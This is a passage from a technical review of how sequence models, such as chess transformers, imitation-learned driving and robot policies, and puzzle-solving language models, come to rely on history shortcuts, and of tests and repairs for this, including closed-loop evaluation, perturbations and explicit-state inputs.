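Random detours may miss the positions where a model is weakest, so Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that search for these positions. Each opponent plays White against the chess model and makes only legal moves. For each legal move, the strongest opponent finds the model's most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that gives this reply the highest probability. An opponent succeeds if the model makes an illegal move at any point in the game.

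The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, on six sets of games, and tested each model from 1,000 openings in its training data. Every model made errors. A model trained on 16 million human games chose a legal move in 99.85 per cent of positions in ordinary test games. If it made errors independently at this rate, it would break the rules in about 7 per cent of games in which it made 50 moves. Against the strongest opponent, it broke the rules in about 39 per cent of games.

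A model trained on ten million random games made legal moves at almost the same rate, 99.86 per cent, but broke the rules in 97.2 per cent of games against this opponent. In about half of these failures, the model predicted that the game had ended when it had not. Such a mistake is weaker evidence that the model had lost track of the pieces than an illegal move is.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that random games teach the state better. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model trained on human games did well because it kept choosing sensible moves, which led back to familiar positions. They tested this by starting from random legal openings, and the model's apparent reliability turned out to depend on familiar games. The opponent succeeded in 66.7 per cent of games after 20 random moves, 78.5 per cent after 40, and 86.4 per cent after 60.

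Some models also relied on the length of the game. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models that had done well up to that point suddenly failed after it. The length of the game is not part of the state, so it can only be a surrogate. However, these models used the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate embedding for each place in the input and has no trained embeddings for places beyond the longest training game. Models with the LLaMA design, which represents places differently, sometimes kept playing legally after 150 moves, but they also became less reliable.

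### What happens when the model receives the board

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár reach a more favourable conclusion in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (October 2025). They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 526 million positions, each labelled with the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish. They excluded from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the model on such positions.

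The model chose a legal move in every ordinary test position. It did so 97.2 per cent of the time on positions with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, and 96.45 per cent of the time on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. It still chose a legal move 90.2 per cent of the time on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

But this model was given the current position in FEN notation, with no list of moves, so the study tests whether a model can apply the rules to an unfamiliar state, not whether it can work out the state from the history. Its results therefore don't conflict with those of Balogh and Jelasity.

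Together, the two studies might suggest that chess models have more trouble tracking the board than applying the rules. But the studies are hard to compare, because their models differ in size and training data, and only one study used an opponent that looked for mistakes. Some of the errors may also have causes other than losing track of the board. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square clearly has the wrong board, but one that chooses a piece that is blocked, or that has to stay in place to protect the king, may have misapplied the rules. Errors of this second kind were among the most common for every model in the adversarial games. Mészáros and colleagues found the same weakness in a model that is given the board. On puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, all of its illegal moves would have exposed its own king to attack.

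A better test would be to train the same network twice on the same games, once with lists of moves and once with positions, and then test both versions on the same unfamiliar positions. Errors that only the version trained on moves makes would suggest that it has trouble tracking the state.

### Decoding the board does not show that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the model may not use that information to choose its moves. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with a second opponent, which chose the moves that made a linear probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have caused the model to make mistakes too.

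The opponent made the probe less accurate, but it caused errors less often than an opponent that moved at random. Against the model trained on ten million random games, it caused an error in 54.1 per cent of games, compared with 67.3 per cent for the random opponent. Only 14.4 per cent of the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board predicted by the probe.

The researchers also trained some models to report the board while learning to predict moves. With 16 million human games, the resulting probe was right for almost every square in ordinary games, but the extra training had little effect on how often the strongest opponent succeeded. Only 2.3 per cent of the illegal moves caused by the second opponent would have been legal on the decoded board, so the probe's board was usually good enough to rule out the model's move.

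The two studies examined different parts of the network, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT. Balogh and Jelasity read the last layer, where the network may have finished using the board. Li and colleagues edited the activations from the fourth layer onward. Their probe's error rose from 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer to 4.6 per cent at the last, which suggests that the final layer preserves the board less well. The chess experiments show that the board decoded from the last layer has little influence on the move. Testing whether the chess model's earlier layers use a board would require editing them as Li and colleagues did.

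Some tests distinguish the two views better than others. The last column of the table describes local rules that work only in familiar games.

| Test | If the model uses a full board | If it combines local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in ordinary games | Almost all legal | Can also be almost all legal |
| Read the board with a probe | Succeeds | Can also succeed |
| Edit the board inside the network | Predictions fit the new board | Predictions fit it only in part, or not at all |
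| Compare two move orders that reach one position | Same continuations accepted | Some continuations differ |
| Force detours or search for illegal replies | Moves remain legal | Errors increase as games become less familiar |

A model can also combine both mechanisms. If editing its internal board changes its moves as expected, but two move orders that reach the same position still produce different continuations, the later layers probably use a board that the earlier layers compute inconsistently. To check this, one could copy the activations that represent the board from one move order to the other. If the differences disappear, the fault lies in how the model computes the board, but if they remain, some other information about the history is affecting its moves.

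## Run the model on its own trajectories

Driving researchers call a test on recorded data open-loop, because the next input comes from the recording regardless of what the model predicted. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated or real car, so its actions affect its next input.

An open-loop test can't rule out a history shortcut, because every history in it contains some of the expert's decisions. If the expert has already started braking for a pedestrian, a policy that copies the braking will score well even though it might never have started braking on its own.

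### Cars that copy their own past

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found this fault in a driving model trained on about 60 days of continuous driving. The model receives a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other vehicles, with a trail of points marking the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. In the recordings, a car close to a stop sign is usually already slowing down, so the model can predict the stop by extending the trail. In a closed-loop test, the trail comes from the model's own driving. If the model stops only when it is already slowing down, it never begins to slow down and drives past the sign.

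Their remedy was to hide the trail in half of the training examples and show only the car's current position, so the network had to use other cues, such as the sign itself. All the models they compare include this remedy, so the paper doesn't measure how much it helps. But these models did well at stop signs and red lights in 20 simulated scenarios of each kind.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) measured a similar fault, which they call the inertia problem. Their policy receives one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. It has no explicit history, but a speed of zero indicates that the car has been braking. In the recordings, a stopped car is almost always still stopped in the next frame, so the policy learns to associate standing still with not accelerating. When the car stops in a rollout,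 it may never start again.

The researchers tested policies in the CARLA simulator and counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. The table shows results in a town and weather that the policies had not seen in training. The timeouts include both cars that never restarted and cars that were too slow.

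| | 10 hours of training data | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Empty town, reached the goal | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Empty town, timed out | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Regular traffic, reached the goal | 56.7% | 42.7% |
| Regular traffic, timed out | 6.0% | 28.0% |

In the training town and weather, at most 3 per cent of episodes timed out with either amount of data, so even a closed-loop test there would not have revealed the problem. More data could also reduce timeouts, which fell from 12.7 to 7.7 per cent on empty streets in the new town with familiar weather. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that extra recordings can do harm when they mostly repeat common behaviour, because rare situations then make up too little of the data. Also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

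*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) finds that the inertia problem mostly affects policies that receive their own speed or previous commands. It also notes that each additional input makes the training data sparser.

### Good scores without a view of the road

For several years, researchers compared driving systems on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. A system predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and its error is the average distance from the path that the human driver took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network for this task without camera input. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also removed the car's past positions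 from the input, leaving only its current motion and the navigation command. The table compares these networks with two full driving systems, UniAD and VAD.

| System | Input | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras and command | 1.03 m |
| Zhai and colleagues | Past positions only | 0.97 m |
| Continue straight ahead | Current speed only | 0.83 m |
| VAD | Cameras, own motion and command | 0.37 m |
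| Li and colleagues | Current motion and command | 0.35 m |
| Zhai and colleagues | Past positions, current motion and command | 0.29 m |

The collision rates didn't separate the systems well either. The best network of Zhai and colleagues had a rate of 0.19 per cent and VAD had 0.14 per cent, a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The navigation command also reveals part of the trajectory that the model has to predict, because "turn left" means that the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds.

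These scores are possible because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the data. They show that a system can do well on this test without cameras, but not whether VAD uses them. Li and colleagues tested this by giving VAD blank images. It could no longer detect objects or road markings, yet its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed in its input, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

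The blank images are better evidence of a shortcut than the altered speed. Speed is part of the state, so a car really moving at half the speed should plan a shorter path. But a planner that needs to see the road should do much worse without images. The damage was clearer in the rate at which VAD's planned paths crossed the edge of the road, which rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent.

### How driving evaluation stands in 2025 and 2026

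Newer tests make it harder to score well from the car's motion alone. NAVSIM, now the most common, selects more difficult recorded moments and simulates the planned path for four seconds. It checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress. On the first version of NAVSIM, a simple network that receives only the car's motion and the command scores 66.4 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR, a leading camera-based system.

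However, in *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) reached 91.1 without any view of the current scene by replacing DrivoR's camera input with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. This information can show the layout of the road and where traffic is usually heavy, but not where other cars are now or whether a light is red. In most of the system's stops at red lights or crosswalks that they examined, the recorded motion showed that the human driver had already begun to brake, so the system only had to continue braking for the remaining seconds.

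The table shows how the same approach performed on other benchmarks. The Bench2Drive systems were trained separately, and scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

| Test | With cameras | With memory instead |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, open loop | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, same scenes in closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop | 61.0 | 34.7 |
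| HUGSIM-nuScenes, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 |

RealEngine provides the most direct comparison, but it has only 14 of these scenes. In closed loop, the system receives recorded motion only at the first step, and after that the motion comes from its own driving. On Bench2Drive, every car starts from a standstill, so even the first step doesn't show what an expert had begun to do. The small gap on HUGSIM-nuScenes shows that a closed-loop test can also be too easy. Löwens and colleagues point out that the HUGSIM-nuScenes scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes.

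*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested four leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. The models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully on NAVSIM, but completed only 9 to 68 per cent in three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings, even under a more lenient rule. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent. On average, models passed 64 per cent of turns in the simulator on which their developers had trained or reported them, and 36 per cent elsewhere. A closed-loop score from one simulator may therefore not carry over to another.

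Open-loop scores can still help rank systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores. The older distance error predicted driving scores poorly. Among seven systems, UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score. Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that any single system is free of a shortcut, because all the systems could share it. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence because they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends testing on at least one benchmark based on real recordings and one closed-loop benchmark in which other road users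 react.

### Change the conditions on purpose

An undisturbed rollout can also fail to reveal a shortcut. The taxi model trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of its own routes but usually failed after one forced detour. A tester therefore has to create cases where the suspected surrogate no longer predicts the right action. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Change | Surrogate it can expose | Visible sign |
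|---|---|---|
| Start in the middle of the task | Number of steps so far, or place in a routine | A robot repeats work that is already done |
| Pause or slow the episode | Elapsed time, or the previous action | A robot stops on schedule with the work unfinished, or a car stays still after the pause |
| Push the system off its path | Previous action, or length of the history | The policy continues as before and makes no correction |
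| Lengthen the episode | Length of the input | Performance drops suddenly at a particular length |
| Change the state but not the past | Previous action, or place in a routine | A car ignores a light that has just changed, or a robot reaches into a drawer that is stuck |

The last change is the easiest to interpret, because the history is the same until the moment of the change. Bansal and colleagues used a version of it on their final model. They ran 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign in the drawing, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. The model behaved correctly in all of them. Reaction time also matters, because a policy that ignores a green light until the car behind it moves is not reacting to the light.

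The other changes need more care. If a robot starts with one spoonful of sugar already dissolved in the coffee, it can't see how much is there, so the tester has to supply a history that shows the first spoonful. Lengthening an episode may add work as well as time, which makes any policy more likely to fail. Adding only waiting time avoids this. After any change, the tester should confirm that the expert or another controller can still finish the task.

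A single trial of each change isn't enough, because small differences in the starting conditions can change the result. In one of their simulators, Gao and colleagues started every turn from eight slightly different positions, angles or speeds. Most models had mixed results on 23 to 41 per cent of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. As harmless controls, the researchers restarted a drive without changing anything, which reproduced the original exactly, and moved the car five centimetres sideways at the junction, which caused a failure in only one of 176 runs.

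### Shortcut or compounding error?

Compounding errors can also make a policy do well on recordings and badly in rollouts, so a gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores doesn't prove that the policy learned a shortcut.

A better test is to train two policies separately, with the same network and demonstrations, one with the history and one without, and test both under the same changes. Suppose the policy with history succeeds in 90 per cent of ordinary rollouts but only 40 per cent after a push. If the policy without history falls from 85 to 75 per cent, the history probably causes most of the drop. If it falls from 85 to 35 per cent, the main problem is more likely that neither policy has learned to recover.

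*DriveMLP* (2026) shows how a useful input can harm a cloned policy. It compares planners trained with and without information about the car's own motion, and reports these driving scores on nuPlan, another driving benchmark.

| Planner | Without own motion | With own motion |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, behaviour cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Small network, reinforcement learning in closed loop | 78.79 | 90.38 |

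The same information helped the planner that learned from the results of its own driving, so it must be useful for the task. The cloned transformer seems to have learned to use it wrongly. But the table doesn't rule out the other explanation, that an extra input makes unfamiliar combinations more common. Errors biased towards the previous action would suggest copying. A tester can also add a policy that receives random noise in place of the history, like the comparison policies of de Haan and colleagues. This controls for the size of the input, although noise doesn't reproduce the feedback from the policy's own actions.

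When the task requires memory, the tester can use the simulator to give the missing part of the state to the policy that has no history. Clearing the history at the moment of failure can provide further evidence, as in the navigation experiments, but it may remove information that the policy needs.

The place where a failure begins is another clue. A car with the inertia problem can be stopped in the middle of its lane on an ordinary street, with no accumulated steering error. In *LaWanle*, by contrast, one model's path inside a junction strayed too far from the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and in 12 per cent when it drove by itself.

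To find the cause, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction. Rotating it in the direction each model handled worse made the three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they had passed without the rotation. The researchers then reran failed turns, rotating each new plan to cancel the car's current heading error. These corrections were typically less than two degrees, but they rescued 36 of 71 turns. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only three. The results suggest that the models corrected heading errors too weakly, but they don't show whether past motion contributed to this.

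*ChauffeurNet* reports a similar case. Its simplest model was trained with the trail hidden in half of the examples, so copying is probably not the main cause of its remaining failures. When Bansal and colleagues placed the car off-centre at the start of a curve, this model failed to recover in all 20 scenarios. Models also trained on artificially pushed trajectories recovered in at least half, and the final model recovered in all of them. On ordinary recordings, though, the simplest model had a lower error than the final one.

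### The best one-step predictor can fail on its own outputs

A third possible cause of failure is that the predictor's input leaves out part of the state, even though the predictor has learned everything the recordings can teach it. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) shows this with a number series in which each value equals the one three steps earlier. The state is the last three values, but the predictor receives only the last two. Suppose the recordings contain the following three cases, and the first two are equally common.

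| Last three values | Predictor's input | True next value | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |

The predictor can't distinguish the first two cases, so the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, halfway between 1 and −1. If the predictor then continues from its own output, its next input is 1, 0, which matches the third case, so it predicts −1. But the true value at that step is 1 in both of the first two cases, because the value three steps earlier was 1.

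A predictor that predicted 1 from the input 1, 0 would get this second step right but the recorded third case wrong. The best predictor for the recordings is therefore not the best one for its own outputs. Marking each value as recorded or generated would resolve the conflict, because the predictor could then give a different answer when it had generated the 0 itself. This resembles the two-door example, where the model had to treat its own picks differently from the expert's.

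In the third case, the predictor outputs −1 and then receives 0, −1, an input that appears nowhere in the table. Any two predictors that agree on the recorded inputs get the same score, even if they give different answers on this one. Green and colleagues prove this in general: if the best one-step predictor can reach an input outside the range of the recorded ones by running on its own outputs, other predictors can match its score exactly and behave differently in a rollout. Forecasters already knew that the best one-step method may not be best over several steps, but this result shows that the one-step score may not even determine what a predictor does in a rollout.

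Training on the model's own predictions doesn't reliably solve this. The researchers tried scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces recorded inputs with the model's predictions during training. In the last third of a 20-step forecast, it lowered the error by 11 per cent on a simulated chaotic series, raised it by 6 per cent on temperatures from an electricity transformer, and made little difference on weather data. When the generated values were marked, the average error on the transformer data fell by 4 per cent instead of rising, but this gain varied widely between runs. On weather data, marking them raised the average error in the first third of the forecast by 58 per cent, again with large variation.

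In the three-step series, a predictor that receives the last three values has the whole state and makes no errors in either test. A tester with access to a simulator can run the same check on a policy by adding the missing part of the state to its input and retraining it. If the policy still fails under the same changes, missing information can't fully explain the failure.

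## Repair by changing which history the model sees

If a policy performs better without its history, the simplest repair is to remove it. But many tasks require memory, so a developer has to work out which parts of the history the policy doesn't need.

### What the input has to preserve

Let $g(h)$ be the part of a history $h$ that the policy receives, including the current observation. This input is sufficient if it never makes two histories look the same when they require different actions:

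$$g(h) = g(h') \;\Rightarrow\; A(h) = A(h').$$

As before, $A$ gives the set of right next actions. The condition concerns only the next action because the system can select a new $g(h)$ from the full record at every step. A running summary that replaces the record must meet a stricter condition. It may merge two histories only if they lead to the same state, because later steps can't recover what it dropped.

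The password 1112134 shows how to apply the condition. The last press doesn't determine the next digit, as the first section explained, and the last two presses aren't enough either. The last two presses are 1, 1 after both the second and third press, but the next digit is 1 after the second press and 2 after the third. The last three presses always determine the next digit.

However, a window measured in seconds doesn't guarantee that the policy sees three presses. In this task, Mark and colleagues gave their plain-history policy four past frames, one second apart. If the robot pauses for longer than those frames cover, the window may contain no presses.

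The table lists the main choices, from the simplest to the most selective.

| What the policy receives | When it is suitable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current input only | The input shows the whole state, as in a half-finished Sudoku | A speed reading can still reveal the previous action |
| A short window | The last few moments reveal everything hidden, such as another car's speed | Successive frames reveal the previous action, and a delay can push an important event out of the window |
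| Past actions with added noise | The policy needs some record of its actions but shouldn't rely on their exact values | Images may still reveal the actions, and too much noise removes useful information |
| Selected key moments | A few recognisable events determine the next action, such as each spoonful of sugar | The system may miss an event or detect one that didn't happen |
| An explicit state | Someone can define the state and update it reliably | An error in one update carries over to later steps |

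Adding noise to the history is a milder change than hiding it, as *ChauffeurNet* did with the car's past motion in half of its training examples. In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) add noise to the past actions that a diffusion policy receives. At each refinement step, these past actions contain slightly less noise than the future actions the policy is producing, so the early steps receive only a rough record of the past and the last step receives a clean one. In one of their tasks, a robot must infer a block's friction from its own earlier pushes, which would be impossible without past actions. They report that the policy was more robust on this task with the added noise than with clean past actions.

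### Why the policy loses count

Mark and colleagues used the password task to find out why a policy with plain history does worse than one that is told how many buttons it has pressed. They trained a probe to read the number of presses from the policy's internal features and compared policies trained on action chunks of 10 and 50 steps.

The probe worked well for both policies on new expert recordings. On the policies' own rollouts, its error was 2.9 times as high with the long chunks and 7.2 times as high with the short ones, where its accuracy was close to chance.

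Shorter chunks also greatly reduced the success of the policy with history, but made little difference to a policy that received the true count. A policy trained on 50-step chunks but carrying out only 10 steps before predicting again still did much better than one trained on 10-step chunks. The benefit of longer chunks must therefore come largely from training the policy to predict further ahead, probably because the arm's current motion reveals the next few actions, while later actions depend more on which button comes next.

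The researchers then trained the image encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, to predict the true count as well. This improved its predictions on new expert recordings, but on rollouts accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Guessing evenly among the seven possible counts would give 14 per cent. Task success, measured as the share of buttons pressed in the right order, fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent.

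Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the shortage of varied histories, which they call a lack of coverage. Other features of an expert recording, such as the pace of the arm's movements, may predict the count as well as the presses do. An encoder trained to predict the correct state, here the true count, can therefore still rely on those features instead of the presses.

The experiment rules out the idea that the policy fails only because nothing in its training requires it to count. It is weaker evidence that the policy fails because its training data doesn't cover the histories that arise in rollouts, since the researchers didn't vary coverage while keeping the extra objective. One way to test this would be to label rollout histories with the true count and add them to the training data. If coverage is the problem, accuracy on new rollouts should recover.

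A separate experiment, in which a real robot swaps two mugs, provides more direct support. Adding demonstrations at first made the plain-history policy worse, perhaps because they introduced more varied behaviour. With enough of the 900 available demonstrations, the policy matched the researchers' method.

### Keep only the key moments

That method is called Big Picture Policies, or BPP. It gives the policy the current observation and a few earlier images, called key frames, that show important events. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, looks for these events about once a second. If $\phi(o_t)$ is 1 when it detects the event in observation $o_t$ and 0 otherwise, the key frames are the images at the times

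$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \phi(o_t) = 1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1}) = 0\}.$$

The second condition keeps only the first of several successive detections, so a drawer that stays open produces one key frame. In the coffee example, failed attempts to scoop sugar produce no key frames, so the smooth and clumsy histories give the policy nearly the same input. The vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, takes three to five seconds to respond, so during training the system withholds key frames from the latest three seconds to teach the policy to work with the delay.

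Mark and colleagues tested BPP on four tasks with a two-armed robot. In Marshmallows, the robot puts exactly two handfuls into a bowl that may already contain some, then presses a button. In Drawer Search, it looks for keys in six drawers. In Stacking Puzzle, it sorts three stacked pieces and then rebuilds the stack in its original order. The table also includes past-token prediction, which trains a policy with plain history to also predict its past actions.

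| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | 65% | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Mug Replacement | 60% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Stacking Puzzle (partial credit) | 56% | 52% | 21% | 6.5% |
| Drawer Search | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Average of the four | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The paper's headline 70 per cent improvement compares the averages for BPP and past-token prediction, which differ by 22 percentage points. These averages mix success rates with partial scores for Stacking Puzzle, where each method completed only two of 18 trials. The Drawer Search result is also based on 18 trials, and BPP completed six of them.

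In Drawer Search and Marshmallows, the robot did worse with plain history than with no history. In Marshmallows, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had succeeded. It seemed to act on its place in the demonstrated routine instead of on what had just happened.

BPP avoids much of this by having a developer decide which events matter and write a separate prompt for each task. In the Marshmallows prompt, the developer asks whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl, but tells the model to answer yes if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before. An empty gripper also meets that criterion, which may explain some of the false detections that made the robot press the button too early.

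In Mug Replacement, the researchers gave the model the first image of the episode, which contains all the necessary information, instead of the detected key frames. The success rate rose from 60 to 70 per cent, so detection errors explain only part of the remaining failures. Mark and colleagues suggest that language models could write the criteria for new tasks. Someone would still have to check that the chosen events include everything the task requires.

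### When plain history is good enough

Agarwal and colleagues trained a plain-history policy to high success on their own version of the marshmallow task, with only 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 observations. Their network design, robot and surroundings all differed from those in BPP, so the result doesn't show that the network design was responsible for the success.

They also studied tasks in which a robot moves a block to the centre of a table and then returns it to its original place. They recorded how often the robot returned the block to any of the possible places, and how many of those returns were to the right one. When the robot had to push the block and was trained on few demonstrations, long histories often prevented it from completing the movement. When it did complete the movement, it usually chose the right place, so the long histories had harmed its handling of the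 block more than its memory.

This result is compatible with the failed count in the password task, because the robot can read the block's original place from an early image, while counting requires it to combine several events.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a single policy on histories of different lengths. With half the usual number of demonstrations, its success rate was 1.25 to 2 times the best rate achieved by simply lengthening the history, depending on the task. They suspect that the shorter histories reduce overfitting. A developer can therefore try a better network, more demonstrations or a mixture of history lengths before building an event detector.

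### Give a language model the current board

For some tasks, a program can compute the entire state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, by Yuan and Xie, introduces the idea with a combination lock. The lock has ten positions and two actions at each. The right action moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start.

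A small network that received its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while a network that received the list of all its past actions hadn't reached the goal after 800,000. The first network had to learn the right action for only ten inputs, whereas there are more than a million possible lists of just 20 actions.

Yuan and Xie then compared three designs for language models that solve puzzles one move at a time:

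- The action-sequence design gives the model the starting board and a list of its moves.
- The explicit-state design gives it only the current board. After each move, a second model predicts the new board.
- The combined design gives it the current board as well as all earlier boards and moves.

They first trained the models briefly on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed puzzles. The table shows the average success of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, over 128 attempts at each test puzzle. The harder puzzles have more blank squares or need more moves than those in training.

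| Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves | 92.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Current board | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| Current board and full history | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| *Harder puzzles* | | | |
| Starting board and moves | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Current board | 77.8% | 31.6% | 42.6% |
| Current board and full history | 71.2% | 30.2% | 16.9% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures for the first row (93.5, 2.3 and 0.1 per cent). The Sudoku puzzles had only six blank squares, or ten in the harder set, which may explain why every design did well on them.

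The second model, which predicts the board, can also make mistakes. Yuan and Xie derive a limit on the harm. Suppose a task has $H$ moves with a reward of at most 1 for each, and the prediction is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per move. The chance that the predicted board is wrong at any given move is then at most $H\varepsilon$. A wrong board can distort the estimated advantage of an action by at most $2H$. Over $H$ moves, the loss from wrong boards is therefore at most

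$$H \times H\varepsilon \times 2H = 2H^3\varepsilon.$$

This grows much more slowly than the number of possible action sequences. The errors seem to have mattered little. In a separate test with the true board, the combined design scored 89.1, 58.2 and 44.2 per cent on the three puzzles, about the same as with predicted boards.

### A shortcut, or a state that is hard to compute?

The gap between the first two designs doesn't by itself show that the action-sequence model learned a shortcut. That model has to work out the board from the moves, while the explicit-state model is given the board. A model could get the board wrong without relying on any irrelevant feature of the history.

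Other results in the paper suggest different causes for different puzzles. When Yuan and Xie trained the models on a larger set of worked examples, without reinforcement learning, the action-sequence design reached 57.9 per cent on Futoshiki, close to the explicit-state design's 62.5 per cent, so it can compute the board well enough to solve many of these puzzles. It probably scored near zero after reinforcement learning because it almost never received a reward to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers replaced this reward with exact feedback on each move, and the action-sequence model reached 54.8 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for the explicit-state model.

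On Sokoban, training on worked examples left a large gap, 2.2 against 56.2 per cent. A Futoshiki move fills one square and leaves the rest of the board unchanged, but the effect of a Sokoban step depends on where the player, boxes and walls are, so the model has to follow the whole sequence to find the current board. This suggests that the model has difficulty computing the state.

The combined design is a better test for a shortcut because the model sees the current board and the history adds no information. After reinforcement learning, models given both did worse than models given only the board on all three puzzles. The difference was much smaller after training on worked examples. On Sokoban, for example, the scores were 53.6 per cent with the history and 56.2 per cent without it. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the history helped on Futoshiki, raising the score from 36.6 to 50.3 per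 cent. Redundant history can therefore slow learning, but it doesn't consistently make the model worse.

An ablation, which removes parts of the input from a trained model, gives the most specific clue. As the first section described, the combined model lost almost all of its performance without the current board. Removing the history was nearly as harmful on Sokoban, where success fell from 58.2 to 3.1 per cent, even though a model trained on the board alone reached 76.1 per cent.

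The combined model had thus come to depend on a history that the task doesn't require, or at least on its input containing one. Giving it the same board with a different sequence of earlier moves would show whether the content of the history matters, and without that test the evidence for a shortcut is at most suggestive.

These results also apply only to models that have to answer without reasoning. Yuan and Xie ruled out reasoning because Qwen3-4B often worked out future boards by itself when allowed to reason. Letting a model write down the state before it acts may give some of the same benefit without a second model.

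Outside puzzles, the developer first has to decide what the state is. For a coding agent, Yuan and Xie suggest the current code plus the relevant test results and error messages. Websites and many other environments have no such ready-made description. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) proposes that before each action, a language agent describe how the world should look afterwards, in a form it can check against the next observation. This produces a record of verified conditions, but the agent still has to choose conditions that cover everything it will need later.

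### Learned summaries, gates and variable lengths

Many recent robot policies learn which parts of the history to keep. The related-work survey in *VPWEM* (2026) describes systems that average the features of several frames, retrieve selected memories, or combine recent video with a written record of older events.

*HAMLET* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a few learned tokens that summarise each moment and a small network that combines these summaries over time. On three real-robot tasks, average success was 29.2 per cent for a policy with only the current frame, 45.8 per cent for one that received several past frames, and 76.4 per cent for *HAMLET*.

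Dashora and colleagues use a vision-language model only during training, to mark the important parts of past and current images. An encoder learns to produce a summary from which another network can reconstruct those parts, and the policy acts on this summary. Across three simulated tasks and one real one, the policy succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for a key-frame policy modelled on BPP. Dashora's policy took about 50 milliseconds to plan its next actions, a quarter of the time the key-frame policy needed.

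The key-frame policy usually retained the right information but handled objects badly. In a drawer task, all its failures were movement errors, such as freezing while opening the correct drawer. The researchers then trained key-frame policies with exact event times. Randomly shifting those times by a moderate amount improved success, but larger shifts reduced it again. The policy seems to have become sensitive to the exact timing of its key frames, so selecting the right events doesn't remove every surrogate.

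Retrieval keeps the full record and selects from it at each step. In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) train a policy to use only the few past items most relevant to the current situation. The policy also learns to answer questions about the demonstrations, which encourages it to retrieve task-relevant events. It succeeded in 41 per cent of trials, 12 percentage points more than methods with hand-designed selection rules. Limiting the number of retrieved items accounted for 9 points, and training on the questions accounted for 7.

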